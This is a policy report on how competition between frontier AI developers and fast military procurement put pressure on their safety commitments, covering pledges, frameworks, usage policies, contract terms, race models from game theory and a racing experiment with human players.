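# How competitive pressure and fast procurement shape AI developers' safety commitments

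## What safety commitments are and what puts pressure on them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The group is small and has no clear boundary. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and France's Mistral. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

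A safety commitment is a developer's promise, enforceable or not, to limit how it trains, releases or sells its models. A company might promise to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, to refuse certain customers, or to stop training if its safeguards fall behind.

Developers make these promises partly because the law has required little of them. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, which said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, in which early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Most risk management in the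 industry therefore remains voluntary. Anthropic (2026) says it also publishes its own policy to offer an example that other companies can draw on. Another possible motive is that publishing a promise takes little effort and makes a statute look less urgent. Both motives could be at work in the same company, and readers can't tell from its published documents how much each one matters.

### Six forms of one promise

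Commitments come in several forms, which the table lists in rough order of strength.

| Form | Who can change it | How quickly | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public pledge | The developer alone | As fast as it can edit a web page | Nobody, though critics can embarrass the company |
| Safety framework | The developer alone | Weeks or months between versions | The developer's own staff and directors, unless a law adds an outside enforcer |
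| Usage policy | The developer alone | About a month, in OpenAI's latest revision | The developer, by cutting off access |
| Contract term | Developer and customer together | Days, if both want it | Either party |
| Technical safeguard | Whoever controls the running model, usually the developer | Fast for a filter, slower for behaviour that needs retraining | The developer, through software that acts on each request |
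| Legal duty | A legislature | Months or years | Public authorities and courts |

A ban on mass surveillance shows how much a commitment's form matters. OpenAI publicly pledges in its undated *Principles for National Security Partnerships* not to support the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. It defines this as a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring of people within its jurisdiction, along with some specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. On a plain reading, the first part of that definition does not cover a programme that has legal authorisation and some constraints. OpenAI also notes that how it carries out the principles may change.

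Google dropped such a pledge without needing anyone's consent. In 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, the company adopted AI principles and promised not to build weapons or certain surveillance systems. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, traces that history. On 4 February 2025, Google posted revised principles without those promises, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

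In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a release. But the department used export-control powers, citing national security, rather than holding Anthropic to a promise it had made.

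A safety framework is more specific than a pledge, because it is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve now have one. The surveillance ban doesn't fit this form well, because frameworks deal with catastrophic capabilities such as help with biological weapons. A developer would have to rewrite the ban as a rule that takes effect when a model shows a particular capability. For instance, if tests showed that a model could track named individuals in bulk location data without an analyst's help, the company would withhold it from certain customers until stated protections were in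 place.

The company that writes a framework also judges whether it has complied. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline it had set. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests. That may well have been sensible, but Anthropic was judging its own lapse and changing its own deadline. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, four of which took effect between late February and late May 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks and finds that the wording is often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practice of all its peers would reach only 54%.

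A usage policy sets out what customers agree not to use a model for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that these terms carry legal weight, unlike a model card (a developer's fact sheet, which may list unsuitable uses). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations, whether live or by analysing data already collected. Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user. However, Anthropic reserves the right to tailor these restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining protections adequate, so the customers best placed to carry out mass surveillance may be able to negotiate different terms.

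OpenAI works in a similar way. Its *Usage policies* (2026), posted on 21 October and effective from 20 November, require national security customers to get the company's review and approval, and allow case-by-case exceptions for selected partners. National security customers must still follow the company's prohibition on mass domestic surveillance. Both companies can revise their general policies without a customer's agreement, though Anthropic promises to email customers when it changes its policy. Enforcement also depends on seeing what customers do, and OpenAI accepts that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive government settings.

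Once a rule is a contract term, the developer can't change it alone. Some contracts incorporate the rule by reference. Anthropic's terms for government buyers who purchase through the reseller Carahsoft, for example, make compliance with its usage policy a condition of using the service. Other contracts spell out the restriction. On 2 March 2026, two days after publishing an account of its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced extra wording that rules out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", including through personal data bought from commercial sources. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. People who suspect that an agency has used the model to watch them generally can't sue under the contract, because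 they aren't parties to it, and they would have trouble finding out whether it had happened.

Technical safeguards work directly on the model's behaviour. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, or run a classifier (a second, smaller model) that blocks them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. But a model may not recognise every case, because surveillance breaks down into ordinary clerical steps, like matching names across two spreadsheets or summarising a log of movements, and a filter that processes one step may be unable to detect the purpose of the whole job. OpenAI explains that the Model Spec also contains public commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour, and its example comes from the same set of red lines. Control over the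 hardware also matters, because a developer that hosts the model can update or remove a filter at will, whereas a customer with its own copy might be able to run the model without one.

A legal duty is the only form of safety commitment that a developer and its customer cannot jointly waive, at least in principle. In practice, the protection can be much weaker, as California's law shows. The law contains no surveillance ban, and it defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government. It does make large developers' safety frameworks enforceable in court by requiring developers to comply with them, but only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes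 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

A legally binding surveillance ban would therefore have to come from other statutes, chiefly those that govern what the state itself may collect. These statutes may lag behind the technology. TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the first wording of the company's Pentagon deal left open questions about new ways AI could enable *legal* surveillance.

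### Rivals, a large buyer and the public

The first source of pressure is competition between developers. A company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months to win customers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that if one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. It therefore matters whether a commitment is unilateral, meaning the developer keeps it whatever its rivals do, or conditional, meaning it holds only if a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic (which rewrote its framework in February 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors.

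The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Developers reasonably reply that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both now endorse the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. The changes to the pledges are documented, but the claim that competition caused them is an inference, since a company may also drop a rule because it proved unworkable.

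Pressure from a large buyer is more direct, because the buyer can ask a developer to remove a specific restriction. In 2025 US law enforcement agencies were already frustrated by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, according to a Semafor report that Gizmodo summarised. The larger clash came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and OpenAI quickly made its own deal. Unlike most customers, a government can also regulate or penalise the firms it buys from.

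The principled defence of the buyer's position is that voters can choose and remove governments, but not the managers of an AI company. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. The opposing worry is that requiring uses to be lawful restricts little when legislators haven't yet considered what the technology makes possible.

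Customers and staff mostly push towards stricter limits. Customers can leave, and researchers with rare skills can quit or speak out. Public criticism led OpenAI and the Pentagon to reopen their surveillance terms within days, though the new language had not been formally signed when Axios reported it in *Scoop* (2026). The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised more questions about how far it would go to meet the government's wishes. Public pressure can also fade. Google dropped its pledge less than seven years after the Project Maven outcry.

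### How a government buys AI, and why it hurries

Procurement is how a government chooses suppliers and agrees terms with them. Traditionally, an agency writes down what it needs, invites offers, scores them against stated criteria and awards a contract. Security officials must then authorise any software before it runs on government networks. These steps guard against favouritism, waste and faulty equipment, and they can take years. That delay is tolerable for a ship, but an AI model may be several generations out of date by the time the process ends.

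The Pentagon has faster ways to buy, including "other transaction agreements", which fall outside many of the usual contracting rules. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI and innovation. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises them. The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that a statute doesn't impose. One project aims to give about three million civilian and military staff access to frontier models.

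The same strategy called for models without usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until early July 2026, to add an "any lawful use" clause to every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier.

Apart from speed, there is a practical case for this because a commander planning an operation has good reason to be wary of depending on a policy that a private company can rewrite with a month's notice. But Holland & Knight sees a tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI. The 30-day target leaves little time to test a new model in military conditions or negotiate exceptions, and a supplier that insists on either risks losing the sale to one that doesn't.

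### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these pressures with formal models of a race between developers, which show what follows from given assumptions about payoffs and information. Real companies may not fit those assumptions. Experiments and simulation games show how people behave, usually with modest stakes and players who don't run AI companies. Expert surveys record informed opinion.

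Policy texts are more reliable evidence of what changed and when, because anyone can compare dated versions. They are much weaker evidence of why a company made the change. Compliance audits such as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* check promises against what companies have disclosed, so a company that keeps its promises without disclosing it can look the same as one that does nothing.

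Public statements, court filings and press reports establish the order of events in the Pentagon dispute fairly well. They are less reliable on what was said in private, since most of the people describing it had a stake in the outcome. Only parts of the contracts are public, and one of the parties often chose which passages to release. Court rulings decide whether the government acted lawfully, not whether a supplier's restrictions were wise. App data can show that users left a product but not why, and polls record reasons and attitudes that people may never act on. The statutes that cover frontier AI set out what developers must do, but they are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

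## Formal models of racing between developers

To build a formal model of a race, a researcher specifies the competitors, what they know and how much they value each outcome, then works out what they would do if each acted in its own interest. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Expressing the race in algebra lets researchers see when the claim that competition reduces safety holds.

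### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that later work keeps returning to. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

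Once a team wins the race, only its own precautions matter. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and it regards a rival's safe and successful AI as just as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

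The maximum capability μ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When μ is 10, that is usually too little to make up for a difference in skill, but when μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one.

How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team stops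 cutting where the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n). If this exceeds 1, the team takes full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s × e is no greater than Δ. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e and still win, but this level is very low when a rival is close behind.

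With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the top row at full enmity, two teams choose s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no disaster, while five teams choose s = 2/(1 × 5) = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

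Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever there is any risk to reduce. The effect of adding teams is less uniform than the table suggests. When teams know either nothing about capabilities or everything about them, adding teams increases the risk, except where teams that know nothing still take full precautions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers it from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

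Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the other parameters. At full enmity public knowledge is worse, but with two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, private knowledge carries a 78% risk and public knowledge 67%. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard and suggest that, where capability or enmity is high, teams might do better to keep what they know secret. This result weakens the case for more disclosure by developers, though later models give reasons to doubt it.

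### What rivals can see

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, they concluded that public information about rivals tends to be less risky than private information. The race in *Racing to the precipice* is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree.

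Letting developers respond to each other over time makes a larger difference. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so none of them can respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. Each further step raises a firm's profits by some percentage but carries some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the gain outweighs the risk, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk outweighs the gain, a firm wants to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

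If each firm can see instantly what the other is doing, the outcome is fairly good. A firm that stops at the critical point knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop might wait a long time while its rival pulls ahead. With very slow detection, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If trust is low, meaning that each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection somewhat can do harm at first, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

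*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. It is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps its best models internal for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

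None of this refutes the original finding about information. Publishing a benchmark score shows rivals how strong a company is, which may tempt a close competitor to cut corners, whereas letting inspectors confirm that it has paused a training run shows them what it is doing and gives them a reason to hold back.

### Responsible development as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, describes the problem more generally as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

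Each company faces four possible results. It gets *a* if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts safety while the other cooperates, and *d* if both cut. If it believes the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Companies therefore have more reason to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by cheating, and would all suffer more from a general collapse of standards. Askell and colleagues point out that close competition works against several of these conditions at once. They also expect repeated dealings to help, because a company that cheats will have to deal with the same rivals again.

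*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

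This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and build it at the same time. It also gives them a self-interested reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to match its rivals. Incumbents might also want rules that keep newcomers out, and it is hard to tell from a public call for regulation which motive is behind it.

Companies sometimes copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of working out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability r it suffers a setback and loses everything. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers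 who finish together share it.

When the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach it v times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − r. The pair therefore does better by being safe if v × (1 − r) < 1, that is, if r > 1 − 1/v. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. This gives developers a further reason to be unsafe, so imitation favours safety only if r > 1 − 1/(3v).

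If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway, so regulation helps in this range. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for the group and that regulation could do harm. They judge what is better by the developers' average payoff, so if much of the damage fell on the public, regulation might be worthwhile at far lower levels of risk.

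In a longer race, developers earn most of their money along the way, and safe strategies usually prevail, including one that begins safely and then copies the other developer's last move. In some of these longer races, the model supports encouraging more risk. So even within one model, the right policy depends on how far away the finish is, and developers and experts disagree widely about that.

### When competition leaves safety intact

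Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the inequality above, customers who pay more for a safe product raise both *a* and *b*, so caution can be worthwhile even for a company whose competitors aren't cautious. Damages and fines lower *c*. If these effects are large enough, careful companies win sales and competition improves safety.

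The reward for being first may also be smaller than companies suppose, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait to see what regulators want. Falling behind also doesn't always make a competitor reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state lagging in a risky technology waits to use it until it has caught up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Strong hostility is one condition under which this restraint can break down.

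A large lead can protect safety too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government or cloud provider subsidising one developer so heavily that it can win the race and still be very safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but may also make it safer where there are few firms. These results assume that a comfortable leader uses its advantage to take precautions, whereas a real one might use it to extend its lead.

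The forces that restrain drug companies are probably weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm never bought it. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking the largest disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, the harm cancels out when each one compares going first with letting a rival go first. Damages paid only by the company responsible would still affect that comparison.

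### Two sellers and one buyer

All this assumes that customers who care about safety want more of it, but a buyer may instead want a restriction removed. The following example, written for this report, uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any published model.

Two AI companies sell to the same government buyer, which asks both to drop a restriction. The contract is worth 10. If both accept or both refuse, they split the contract and get 5 each. If only one accepts, it gets all 10. The restriction survives only if both refuse, and its survival is worth 6 to each company, whether for reasons of principle or reputation. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

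| | B refuses | B accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refuses** | 11, 11 | 0, 10 |
| **A accepts** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If both companies refuse, each gets 5 from the contract and 6 from keeping the restriction, for a total of 11. A company that accepts while the other refuses wins the whole contract, worth 10, but loses the restriction. This leaves it worse off, so refusing together is stable.

Now suppose each company values the restriction at only 4. If both refuse, each gets 9, but a company that accepts alone still gets 10, so each has a reason to accept. If both accept, each gets only 5, which is worse for both than the 9 from refusing. The threshold is a value of 5, because a company gains 5 in extra contract money by accepting alone.

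If each company again values the restriction at 6 and the buyer fines each refuser 8, refusing together is worth 11 − 8 = 3 to each. Accepting alone is worth 10, so joint refusal is again unstable. The fine doesn't change either company's opinion of the restriction, but they no longer share an interest in refusing, because accepting together gives them 5 each. They would have to value the restriction at more than 13 for joint refusal to be stable.

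Joint refusal is fragile even when it is stable. At a value of 6 with no fine, accepting together is also stable, because a company that refuses alone falls from 5 to 0. By the inequality above, a company should refuse only if it is more than 83% sure that the other will too. If the buyer fines only a company that refuses alone, joint refusal still pays 11, but each company must be about 93% sure of the other. Two competitors might reach that level of confidence over months of talks, but they are much less likely to do so if the buyer wants an answer within days.

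### Unilateral and conditional commitments

Using the same numbers, suppose company A unilaterally commits to refusing the contract and can't take the commitment back. If the restriction is worth 6, company B gets 11 by refusing and 10 by accepting, so it also refuses. If the restriction is worth 4, B gets 9 by refusing and 10 by accepting, so it takes the contract and A gets nothing. A unilateral promise therefore works when it reassures a rival that already wanted to refuse. Otherwise, the rival takes the contract.

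Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result for the race to AGI. According to UChicago Harris, a company that can convincingly commit to more safety and slower progress should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which may leave all of them better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, and a public pledge alone would hardly be enough.

A conditional commitment, in which A promises to refuse only if B does, protects A from refusing alone. At a value of 4, both companies would sign a binding agreement of this kind, because each would get 9 instead of 5. But each could then gain 1 by cheating, so the penalty for cheating must be more than 1. If every refuser were fined 8, neither company would sign.

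In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested voluntary safety pledges in their imitation model. A pledge takes effect only if both developers join. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can punish the cheat by slowing it down. Under some conditions where safety is desirable but unsafe conduct would otherwise spread, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word, punish cheats, and act unsafely towards anyone who won't pledge. Developers who openly decline to join face no punishment, so the scheme leaves room for risk-taking where the danger is low. When punishment harms the punisher too much relative to the cheat, developers who pledge and then break their word begin to appear.

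Experience in real industries also suggests that punishment matters. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemicals industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a lagging company gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something if it collapses. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

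At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Conditional promises, such as the competitor clauses in some safety frameworks, are weak because somebody has to check the condition. If outsiders can't tell whether a rival has kept its side, a company may sincerely believe that the condition has failed, or say so because it is convenient.

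The race models leave out a possible legal obstacle to cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that companies may avoid working together on safety for fear of antitrust action, even if the fear is unfounded. For instance, an agreement to pause development could look like a restriction of output, and an agreement between two sellers to refuse the same customer's terms might look worse.

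### What the models assume about firms

Most of these models end when one developer wins or a disaster occurs. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. A company that loses customers one quarter can win them back, so the pressure to cut corners could be weaker than in a winner-takes-all model, but it could also last much longer.

The models also depend on numbers that nobody has. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no agreed estimate of the chance that skipping a particular test leads to a disaster. Because the models' conclusions reverse at certain thresholds, they can't be used to decide whether the industry needs more regulation or fewer firms without knowing which side of a threshold it is on.

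Haste also does not prove that competition is the cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the motive to hurry into impatience for the benefits, the part of the danger that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Only the last depends on wanting to beat someone. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm with no competitor would also keep developing until the danger outweighed the extra profit. Competition may therefore contribute less to a developer's early release of a model than it seems to.

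The models also represent safety as a quantity, such as the amount of testing a company does, rather than as a public commitment. A company could drop a promise and still spend as much on testing as before, or keep the promise and quietly test less. Applying the models to a change in a published policy therefore requires assuming that the company's safety work changes with it.

Finally, each firm in these models is a single agent that knows its own interests. Askell and colleagues say they don't believe companies care only about profit, but assume it to study a bad case. They add that a real company may neglect safety without deciding to, and that its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken an agreement. People under pressure may also respond to things the equations leave out. In 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by putting volunteers into a simplified race, described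 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

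## Experiments, simulation games and expert surveys on racing

In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of strangers play rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and 340 finished.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Every race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had moved furthest by the end won a prize of 100 points, or 50 each for a tie.

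The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. For instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. The same rule applied to players who tied, but losers kept their points however often they had chosen Unsafe.

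Even the 90% maximum might not deter people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 9 + 50 = 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright with 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. If the rival responds with one Unsafe move, the two tie again and each averages only 54. Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether players expect their rivals to retaliate.

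### What the players responded to

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum. They also expected appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, to affect how often the players chose Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under either maximum, and their choice of gamble didn't predict their behaviour.

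The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than the other groups, and without adjustments the difference is statistically significant. But the three groups took part at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. With adjustments for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

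These results fit poorly with the theory of racing, in which behaviour often changes abruptly at a threshold. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of their own game. At its main setting, Unsafe moves fall from 98% under the 60% maximum to 2% under the 90% maximum, but real players showed no drop. The model comes close to the human figures only when success hardly influences which strategies people adopt.

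The paper's better-known findings come from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns made after the main tests. Such patterns are more likely to be flukes, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and estimates how the state of the race changed the odds of an Unsafe move (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

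The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were multiplied by an estimated 1.8 (e^0.607, from a coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This estimate applies to a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival. For one who had just chosen Unsafe, the multiplier is about 2.7, though the difference could be due to chance.

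The size of the copying effect depends on the statistical method. The researchers had preregistered a different regression, which gives each pair of players its own baseline level of risk-taking. There, the rival's last move multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Neither regression proves that one player's move caused the other's, because each move also reflects everything earlier in the race.

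The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, even though it gave the paper its title. The effect of a player's position depended on what had happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the fullest version of the analysis gives these estimates:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step further behind |
| --- | --- |
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
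| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Players who were behind took more risk mainly when both sides had just been careful. After an Unsafe move of their own, players who were behind took slightly less risk. Even the effect in the first row is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when each player's opening move is left out (p = 0.113). In a simpler version of the analysis that estimates a single effect of position, players who were behind showed no tendency to take more risk.

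Opening moves also predicted later ones. In the fullest analysis, players who began with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of choosing it in later rounds, though this result too falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. These players may have been bolder to begin with, or their first move may have influenced how the rest of the race was played.

Together, these factors explain little of what any one player did. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and reproduced the main coefficients almost exactly. They also trained a program to predict each move from the previous moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. Its accuracy, averaged over Safe and Unsafe moves, was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

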